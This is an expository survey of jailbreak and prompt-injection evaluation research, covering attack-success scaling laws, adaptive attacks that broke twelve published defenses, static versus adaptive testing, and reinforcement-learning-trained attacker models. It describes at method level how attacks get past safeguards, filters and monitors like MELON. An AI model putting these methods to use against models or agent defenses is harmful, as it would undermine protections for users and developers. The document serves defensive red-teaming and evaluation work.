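Running thousands of attempts on every case is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) used an attacker that needs no intelligence, because it only shuffles and recapitalizes the letters of a request at random and sends each variation. With 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The success rate followed a power law, a regular curve that the researchers could extend to larger numbers of attempts.

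Feng and colleagues explain where the power law comes from and use it in a method called SABER. The tester makes n attempts on each case, for example 100, and counts the successes. The method then fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how p varies across the cases. Its parameter α describes how the cases crowd toward p = 0, with a small α meaning that many are nearly immune. For large N, the share of cases still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which gives

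ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken 40% by 0.1^0.4, or 0.40, which leaves 16%. The predicted ASR@1,000 is 84%.

Applying the simple formula with each case's observed success rate as its true p wrongly treats cases with no successes in the first 100 attempts as immune. A case with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 37% chance of producing none in 1,000.

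Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attackers, two targets and two judges. When predicting ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts, SABER was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the alternative by 12.04. For example, random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini reached 92.6% under one judge, where SABER predicted 89.4% and the alternative 77.2%. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised SABER's average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

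In the same data, the ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests. They had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A tester who chose between the two by ASR@1 would have chosen the weaker attack for a threat model in which attackers can make many attempts.

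SABER can also predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that the letter changes would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, and they actually needed 484. For another attacker, Jailbreak-R1, the prediction against the same target was 382 attempts, and it actually needed 320.

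These are good results, but the twelve combinations were all fairly easy to break, with true values of ASR@1,000 between 72% and 100%. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works on a target that resists attack in 95% of cases, where a forecast would be most useful. SABER's prediction was also too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and in a safety test, underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it.

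### Where extrapolation breaks down

The simplest reason a forecast can fail is that some cases are immune to the attack. Under the Beta distribution, the attack eventually succeeds in every case, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues propose a version in which a share π of cases is immune and the curve levels off at 1 − π, but the tester has to estimate π from cases where the attack has not yet succeeded.

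A Beta distribution and the mixture with 37% immune cases both match Opus 4.5's measured ASR@1 and ASR@100, but they give different estimates of ASR@1,000: about 84% for the Beta distribution and 63% for the mixture. The mixture also matches the measured ASR@10 of 33.6%, while the Beta distribution gives about 28%. The better fit favors the mixture, but not strongly enough to rely on it for a product's security.

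A forecast can also be too low. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general form, in which the share of unbroken cases is roughly

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

If some cases have a chance of being broken that is arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If every case has at least some minimum chance of being broken on each attempt, μ is positive and the share of unbroken cases eventually falls exponentially. Suppose that minimum is 0.1%. The exponential factor reduces the unbroken share by only about 10% after 100 attempts, which a tester could easily miss, but by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 attempts.

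A stronger attack can change which of the two forms a target's curve follows. When Halder and colleagues added adversarial text to requests, the curve for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to one. A forecast based on one attacker therefore may not hold for another, even against the same target.

Judging errors also accumulate with more attempts. If a judge wrongly counted 0.1% of failures as successes, independently each time, a perfectly robust target would have a measured ASR@1,000 of 63%. In practice a judge's mistakes probably cluster on particular requests, which makes the inflation smaller, but the choice of judge still mattered in Feng and colleagues' data. After 1,000 rounds of random letter changes, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B had succeeded for 98% of requests according to one judge and 88% according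 to the other.

### Do the attempts learn from each other?

All of this assumes that the attacker starts afresh each time. An adaptive attacker may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. It may also get stuck on a bad idea and do worse than one that starts again. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the chances of success at each attempt, given that all earlier ones have failed, then for a single case

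probability of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_k).

If retries are independent, the chance q that an attempt succeeds stays constant for each case. Differences in q between cases can only make the overall success rate rise more slowly with more attempts. So if ASR@m is a, independent retries can't raise ASR@k above 1 − (1 − a)^(k/m) for any k larger than m, and a higher result suggests that the attacker learned between attempts. Argon's success rate against its own copy was 13% at 150 attempts, which limits independent retries to 26% at 320, but the measured rate was 34%. Learning is the natural explanation because the attacking copies shared notes, although with 100 scenarios some of the excess could be chance. OpenAI's comparison of the same attacker with and without feedback is more direct evidence that learning helps.

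An attacker can improve between attempts and still succeed less often than the limit for independent retries. Shade refines its attacks, yet its success rate against Opus 4.5 without extended thinking rose from 0.7% after one attempt to only 17.5% after 200, where the limit is 75%. Some coding scenarios were probably so much harder than others that the differences hid any improvement.

Attacks that draw on a good supply of ready-made ideas can do at least as well as attacks that learn. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on open models. JailBroken applies one of eight known disguises, chosen at random each time, and learns nothing. PAIR, the loop of trying and revising introduced by Chao and colleagues, used a 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker. GCG uses the target's internals to search for a string of tokens that makes a compliant response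 more likely. Each cell shows ASR@10 on HarmBench, followed by the average computation needed to break half the requests, in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOPs).

| Target | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, early safety training | 50%; 52 | 42%; not reached | 31%; not reached |
| Tulu3-8B, final version | 90%; 26 | 79%; 72 | 54%; 504 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94%; 23 | 97%; 39 | 73%; 400 |
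| Qwen3-4B | 86%; 21 | 98%; 31 | 36%; not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83%; 25 | 75%; 45 | 67%; 189 |

PAIR beat the fixed disguises on two of these five targets and lost on three. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because people had already invented and refined the disguises, while PAIR depended on what a small model could generate. PAIR might well have won more often with a stronger attacker model. The extra safety training in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL made it harder for PAIR to break but much easier for GCG, probably because the training used attacks in ordinary language.

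### Computation as a common scale

An attempt is a poor unit for comparing attacks like these. To make one JailBroken attempt, the program fills in a template, the target responds and the judge reads the result. In one GCG step, the target processes 128 candidate strings and the program also calculates how the target's internals would respond to further changes. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations a computer performs. Running a model costs approximately

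FLOPs = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

A target with 7 billion parameters uses about 3.5 TFLOPs to generate a 250-token response. One GCG step on a 100-token input uses about 180 TFLOPs, roughly fifty times as much. By adding up the computation used by the attacker, target and judge, the tester can compare all three attacks on one plot, showing the share of requests on which each attack succeeds against the total computation used.

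Comparing attacks by computation changes some rankings. Against Qwen3-4B, PAIR has the higher ASR@10, but JailBroken needs a third less computation to succeed on half the requests. The computation needed also depends on the category of harm. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, succeeding on half the requests took about five times as much computation in the hardest category as in the easiest.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, use the same axis for four kinds of attack: optimization like GCG's, prompting in which a model refines its own messages, repeated sampling, and genetic search, which mutates and recombines messages. They fit a saturating exponential to the results. In its simplest form, such a curve is

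success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−C/c)),

where C is the computation spent and c determines how quickly the curve approaches its ceiling. A low ceiling means that an attack runs out of useful ideas however much the attacker spends, while a large c means that it gets there slowly. A single success rate can't separate these two weaknesses.

Prompting attacks were generally the most efficient, and Wang and colleagues argue that prompting makes better use of each revision than optimization does. Goals involving misinformation were easier to reach than others. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on a tiny open model and used them against Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose over the first few steps and then leveled off at about 15%.

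FLOPs can also mislead about robustness, because a GCG step takes more computation on a larger target even if that target is no more resistant. The computation GCG needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold from the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models resist GCG better, but the models also differ about 15-fold in size. The fall in ASR@10 from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance. The absolute totals need some caution too. The total listed for breaking half the requests on the smallest Qwen2.5 model with JailBroken is 8.2 TFLOPs, but a judge with 8 billion parameters would use 32 TFLOPs for a single verdict if it read 2,000 tokens, the approximate length stated for the experiment.

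### How a small search can flatter a defense

More computation doesn't raise success against every target equally, so testing with little computation can make a defense look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) shows this for retrievers, models that rank passages by their relevance to a search query. The attacker takes an irrelevant passage and makes small changes, such as swapping letters and duplicating words, until the passage ranks first. The ranking shows whether the attack succeeded, so no judge is needed.

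The attack is a beam search, which tries several changes to each of its best passages at each step and keeps the most promising results. Tamber and colleagues ran a small search and a large one against an ordinary retriever and one trained to withstand such changes. The large search could try 16 times as many candidates as the small one.

| Search | Ordinary retriever | Defended retriever |
|---|---|---|
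| Small: up to 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 72% | 9% |
| Large: up to 512 steps, 256 candidates per step | 99.7% | 78% |

The defense appears to prevent almost nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when the search is small, but about a fifth when it is large. Tamber and colleagues describe a false sense of robustness, which is a fair description if someone concludes from the 9% that the retriever is safe.

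The defensive training still slowed the attacker by a factor of at least four. In the large search, the average number of steps rose from 63 to 263, even though failed attacks counted as only 512 steps. Whether that is enough depends on how long a real attacker would keep going. The small search happened to stop after most attacks on the ordinary retriever had succeeded but before most attacks on the defended one had. Testers are much less likely to be misled in this way if they increase the budget until the success rates level off, or at least report results for several budgets.

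### Attack computation against defense computation

Defenders can also spend more computation, for example on adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the effects of computation spent on both attack and defense. Their models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker added a few tokens to an input that the model had classified correctly and succeeded if the classification changed.

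Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On movie reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model in one family and succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

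Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attack needed to reach a 2% success rate on spam after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, attack computation rose with training computation at a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for instance, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. With any slope below 1, attack success goes up if both sides double their computation.

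The slope compares growth rates and doesn't show which side uses more computation in total. It leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker must repeat the computation for each new email. Larger models also required more attack computation for the same relative amount of training computation, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage. They are extrapolating from small classifiers attacked by token search, and their conclusion may not apply to a large chatbot facing a model that argues with it in plain English.

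### What FLOPs leave out

An attacker who looks up a working jailbreak in a table uses no FLOPs, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out. This count leaves out the time and computation someone spent finding the jailbreak, which is partly why JailBroken appears to need little computation in Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison. The 2024 paper argues that ready-made attacks have limited value because developers are likely to patch them. That is true of a particular wording but less obviously true of a general technique such as role-play. Training an attacker raises a similar accounting problem, since the computation used for training may be spread over one test or a million.

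The FLOP count also includes computation that a real attacker may not have to provide. The company that runs a chatbot pays for the target's computation, and a user with a free account pays nothing. An attacker who wants a recipe can read the response without using a judge model. For closed models, outsiders usually don't know the number of parameters, so they can't calculate the FLOPs and have to count queries, tokens or money instead.

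Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs don't account for delays or how far an attacker can work in parallel. Ten thousand independent retries can run at once, but an attacker that learns from each response has to wait for it. FLOPs also don't reflect the risk of getting caught. If a service suspends accounts after five suspicious messages, an attacker would willingly use a thousand times more computation on its own machines to cut the number of messages it needs from forty to four.

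## What happens when the attacker does not adapt to the defense?

There is a precedent in image classification. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a bus may mislabel it after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defenses against such altered images, called adversarial examples, and reported good results against existing attacks. Other researchers then broke these defenses with attacks designed specifically for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), as did Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nasr and colleagues, whose team includes Carlini and Tramèr, recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

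The usual attack on a classifier follows the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A defense can stop that attack by scrambling the gradient, but images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling looks for them another way. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images also failed to make it robust. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks against the current version throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they used.

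Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Many test a new defense with jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, or run a generic attack with little compute and don't adjust it to the defense. Part of the reason is that text has no equivalent of the fast algorithms that find image attacks better than any person can. In its original form, GCG sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimize a string of 20 tokens.

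### Twelve defenses that had passed their tests

In a study published in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security in 2026, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They used four families of attack, which all repeat the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring them and using the best to write the next ones.

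- Gradient attacks need full access to the target's internals. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text and used one, GCG, against a single defense.
- Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The attacker had no safety training and received the methods section of the paper describing the defense. It made five attempts per session in 32 sessions for each test case, and its score depended partly on the probabilities the target gave to the desired words.
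- Search keeps a collection of promising attacks, which another model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrites. It needs only the target's output, though against filters it also received the filter's confidence score. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human red-teamers, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

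The table shows the results of the automated attacks. The figure for search is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack.

| Defense | How it works | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | Search, 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search, 95% |
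| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful responses | Reinforcement learning, 98%; gradient, 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning, 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Reinforcement learning, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Search, 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter flags suspicious text | Search, 90%, 94% and 90% |
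| PIGuard | A separate filter flags suspicious text | Search, 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model that reads the input can still repeat a secret phrase | Reinforcement learning, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | Search, 95% |

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring.

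MELON shows most clearly how much an attacker gains from information about the defense. It runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarize what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action again, the planted text probably caused it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a search that used no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because it happened to find instructions that worked only in the first run. When the attacker had information about how MELON worked, it soon wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

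### From 1% to more than 95%

Static and adaptive attacks differed most strikingly against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the three defenses that only change the prompt. On AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that plants instructions in an agent's simulated emails, messages and files, static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. The full results, shown in the table below, are more complicated. Each cell gives the success rate for AgentDojo's static attack, then the rate for search.

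| Model running the agent | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. With no added defense, the static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time, so the low figure is mostly due to the model's training rather than Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting did almost nothing even against the static attack, lowering the success rate only from 30% to 28%.

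The static test is even less useful on GPT-5 Mini, because the attack failed every time without a defense. Any defense added to this model would have scored a 0% attack success rate, even one that did nothing. A tester can catch this by running the static set on the undefended model first. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the same problem with ready-made jailbreaks for 200 HarmBench requests. Some of the jailbreaks failed even on undefended models, so the researchers had a model write new ones until more than 90% of the training requests had a jailbreak that worked without the defense.

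Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness. Their figures support this for three of the four models, but with GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of search from 75% to 47%. The drop could be real or due to chance, since they also report that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that search with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

### Why the results do not rank the defenses

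Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by the results in the table, which would put PIGuard first. They mostly kept the benchmark from each defense's original paper, so the goals and test cases differ, and for each defense they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

PIGuard's 71% also came with a drawback that the success rate doesn't measure. The Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks much of what an agent needs to read will also block some attacks, so it isn't clear how much protection would remain if the developer tuned PIGuard to cause fewer false alarms.

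The search attack was not the strongest possible attacker either. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both search and human contestants, search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. Hundreds of people trying independently have an advantage over one run of a program. Search compared better with individual contestants. Of the three who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than search.

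A near-zero attack success rate may be accurate for some defenses. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading untrusted text, because an injection can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. Such defenses also suit fewer tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that enforce fixed rules outside the model, several of which reportedly almost eliminate attacks on AgentDojo. But MetaSecAlign's developers had also reported a 2% rate on AgentDojo, so a low rate against static attacks doesn't show whether a defense enforces a rule the attacker can't break or relies on behavior the model has learned. Telling the two apart requires examining how the defense works or testing it against attackers who try to get around it.

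### New attacks on the same agent

The CAISI hijacking study, first published in January 2025 when the organization was still the US AI Safety Institute, shows how comparing models only on known attacks can exaggerate progress. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted those attacks much better than its predecessor, which was in a sense a large improvement. But when red-teamers wrote attacks specifically for the newer version, the hijacking rate rose from 11% to 81%.

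The red-teamers wrote these attacks for office tasks, but the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacks seem to have exploited a weakness of the model itself, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the setting where a company uses the agent.

The new attacks were also a fixed list once written, but unlike the old ones, they were developed against this model. A static set of attacks can therefore be strong for a while if it was written recently and against the model being tested.

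### Does the gain come from adapting or from trying again?

An adaptive attacker usually makes more attempts than a static one, so a simple comparison mixes the benefit of adapting with the benefit of extra attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) provide some evidence for separating the two in *Adaptive Adversaries*, an ICML paper. They built 21 scenarios in which an agent must resist manipulation. In one, an agent deciding whether to accept a scientific paper reads a rebuttal that appeals to made-up authority. In another, a coding assistant has to keep an earlier user's password secret. A program checks each response for a specific forbidden output.

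Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models. Each pairing had five runs per scenario, with up to 15 rounds per run. The attacker's memory carried over between rounds, but the target's did not.

| Target | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to the conference gives slightly different 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

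Scoring only the first round would make all three models look nearly unbreakable. But these figures don't prove that the attackers learned anything. If each round against Gemini had an independent 1.0% chance of success, 14% of runs would succeed within 15 rounds. For Opus, no successes in 315 first rounds is compatible with a true rate of 0.6% per round, which would be enough to reach 8.6% within 15 rounds.

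A smaller experiment gives better evidence. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts, either with or without access to their earlier attempts and the target's responses. Attackers with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and those without it succeeded in none of 36. Three scenarios is a small sample, and two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had repaired. Even so, a difference of 11 successes to none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

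In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 57% of runs when the target had no memory of earlier attempts and in 31% when it did. Part of the advantage of adapting therefore depends on whether a service lets an attacker keep opening new conversations.

Jain and colleagues also reduced an adaptive attacker's success by adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the target to distrust later additions that contradict earlier material. Over six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In the two scenarios built on invented authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 runs to none, but the coding assistant leaked the password as often as before. These results are more favorable to prompt-based defenses than Nasr and colleagues' results, but the attacker had only 15 attempts, and in the main experiment the success rate was still rising at the fifteenth.

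### Fixed disguises against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence released the first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* on June 15, 2026, according to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026). Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 against four families of attack. These figures come from a later revision that used a stricter panel of judges.

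| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates (share of attempts) | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback (share of requests) | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| PAIR (share of requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Tree search over revised prompts (share of requests) | 8.5% | 5.0% |

PAIR covered only some of the harm categories, and these differed between models, so its figures are rougher than the others. When results are counted by request instead of by attempt, the fixed disguises succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus and 0.2% against Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests against Opus and more than twenty times as many against Fable 5.

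The gap is wider in some fields. Against Opus, fixed disguises succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on cybersecurity requests, while PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of the requests. PAIR could send up to 96 messages per request, compared with six for the fixed disguises, so the extra tries probably explain some of the gap.

Feedback seems to explain less of the gap than one might expect. About half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 (247 of 477) came at its first step, and a tree search normally writes its first prompts before the target has responded. Even without feedback, a model that writes a new prompt for each request has an advantage over a template that developers have seen many times. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewording did almost as well as the whole tree search. By contrast, the agents in Jain and colleagues' scenarios were almost never compromised in the first round. Feedback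 probably helps more when the attacker has to learn how a particular task works than when it needs only an unfamiliar pretext for asking a question.

Opus responded to 91% of the messages in the persuasion and tree-search tests, and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among the tree-search cases that drew a response, attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mostly from not responding. The original rates are still the right ones for measuring the risk of misuse, because an empty response doesn't help a criminal. The adjusted rates are a warning about what might happen if Anthropic made Fable 5 respond more often.

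### Why testers keep using fixed lists

The main reason for using fixed attacks is money. Timm and colleagues had 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques, 360 harmful requests and four models to test in each full comparison. Even with fixed attacks, they had to screen the combinations on small samples first. An adaptive attack needs a new search against each model, which they considered affordable for a handful of requests but not for a full comparison.

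Some models fail even a cheap static test. Timm and colleagues estimate that random combination alone can find a jailbreak that works across a whole field of harm for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer doesn't need a sophisticated attacker to discover that a model this cheap to jailbreak has a problem.

Fixed lists also make tests repeatable. A developer can send the same messages before and after changing a model to check whether an old weakness has returned. An adaptive attacker might find a weakness in one run and miss it in the next, which makes small changes in the target hard to detect. A list of public jailbreaks also gives a reasonable estimate of the risk from people who copy attacks from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value for this reason, even though their search got past the filters. Whether a test should assume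 a casual attacker or an unrestricted one depends on the threat model.

Fixed attacks improve comparability less than they first appear to. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that wants a shared attack suite, points out that existing benchmarks differ in their requests, attacks and judging, so their success rates are hard to compare. Sending the same messages to every model removes part of this problem but introduces a bias, because the messages may suit one model better than another.

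Jain and colleagues measured how large that bias can be. They saved the messages from 62 successful runs and replayed each sequence three times against each of the three targets. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had broken and in 12% against the others. If a tester collected all the attacks by breaking one model, that model would look far worse than the others even if all of them were equally easy for an adaptive attacker to break. Transfer between two models also depended on the direction. Sequences that had broken GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had broken Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

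Using several models to collect attacks makes the list broader. For each target, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful messages as the best single attacker, although they also used three times as many runs.

### How a fixed list ages

Developers patch the exact wording of public jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues wrote new versions based on their ideas instead of copying the text. Developers may also train a model on the published attacks or on very similar ones. Those attacks then succeed less often, whether or not the model has become better at resisting others.

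A drop in performance on new prompts can reveal this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guardrail models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe, on public datasets and on newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public data, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5 points. Even if the new prompts were harder, that wouldn't explain why Qwen3Guard lost almost nine times as much as Granite-Guardian. Familiarity with the public data is a plausible reason, though the comparison can't show whether Qwen3Guard had trained on those exact prompts.

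Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that a model can gain from learning a benchmark's general format even if it never sees the individual cases, so keeping the cases secret may not completely prevent inflated scores. They write mainly about tests of how well agents find software flaws, where familiarity with old cases makes a model look more skilled than it is. In a jailbreak test, the same familiarity would make the model look safer than it is.

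Researchers can keep using a benchmark long after it becomes obsolete. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of datasets for detecting network intrusions, which were obsolete within two years but stayed in use for over a decade. They propose treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Testers would keep some stable tasks for comparisons over time and regularly add new ones based on recent weaknesses. In a jailbreak benchmark, the stable attacks would show whether old weaknesses had returned, and the new ones would have to come from someone who had recently tried to break the current models. A rising success rate for the new attacks could still mean either that the models had become weaker or that the attackers had improved.

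## What changes when a model is trained to attack?

An adaptive attacker revises its messages during a test, but the model that writes them doesn't change, so nothing it learned carries over to the next test. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The attacker makes many attempts, a judge gives each one a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model to write more messages like those that earned high rewards.

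In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a version of this called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same goal with each other. For each harmful request, the attacker independently writes eight messages. How strongly the training favors a message depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Suppose the target refuses seven of the eight messages, which score 0, and the eighth scores 0.8. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the successful message has an advantage of 2.6 and each of the others has −0.4. If the target refuses all eight, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from these rewards. The attacker therefore needs some early successes, and training can stall if the target is too strong at the start.

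Partial credit helps with this. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored each response from 0 to 10 for relevance to the request, for harm and for detail, and the reward was

relevance × (harm + detail) / 200.

A response with scores of 8, 5 and 7 earned a reward of 0.48, while an off-topic response earned nothing, however harmful it was. The attacker also earned a smaller reward for messages that kept to the original goal, because otherwise it might drift toward easier goals. A program canceled this second reward if the message was formatted like an answer, because attackers often began answering the harmful request themselves in long conversations.

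When OpenAI trained an attacker to test Atlas, its browser agent, it chose reinforcement learning partly because the method can work even when rewards are late and infrequent. An attack meant to make an agent send an email or a bank transfer may take many steps before anyone knows whether it worked.

### A small attacker against GPT-4.1

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained open Qwen models to attack GPT-4.1, using 200 steps on one machine with four GPUs. They then tested the attackers on requests they had not used in training, taken from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each cell shows the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded before and after training, with the same instructions both times. Multi-turn attacks could last up to five turns.

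| Attacker | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8% → 72.5% | 27.5% → 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3% → 79.1% | 59.1% → 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model | 0.0% → 79.1% | not tested |

A separate classifier counted these successes, so the attackers had probably not just learned to score well with the judge that rewarded them in training. The 14-billion-parameter multi-turn attacker also succeeded on 88% to 93% of AdvBench requests against three small models it had not been trained against.

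For the reasoning model, much of the gain came from becoming more willing to attack. At first it often recognized what it was doing and censored itself, but training overcame this after about ten steps. Willingness can't explain the other gains, because removing a model's refusals evidently doesn't teach it how to attack. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed, it succeeded on 22.5% of requests in single-turn attacks and 52.5% in multi-turn ones, slightly less than the ordinary version. A version of GPT-4o retrained to comply with harmful requests succeeded on only 11.6% in multi-turn attacks, or 45.8% when it followed Crescendo, an existing method of gradual escalation.

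These results are evidence against using general benchmark scores to measure attack skill. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained with a different method called SEMA, succeeded on 92.3% of the same requests, far more than the uncensored GPT-4o. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with SEMA did only slightly better, at 92.5%, although its lead was larger on HarmBench (84.5% against 80.5%). On the median slope that Panfilov and colleagues found, an increase from 15.8% to 72.5% would correspond to raising the attacker's MMLU-Pro score from, for example, 55% to 85%, but 200 steps of jailbreaking practice almost certainly did not raise it that much.

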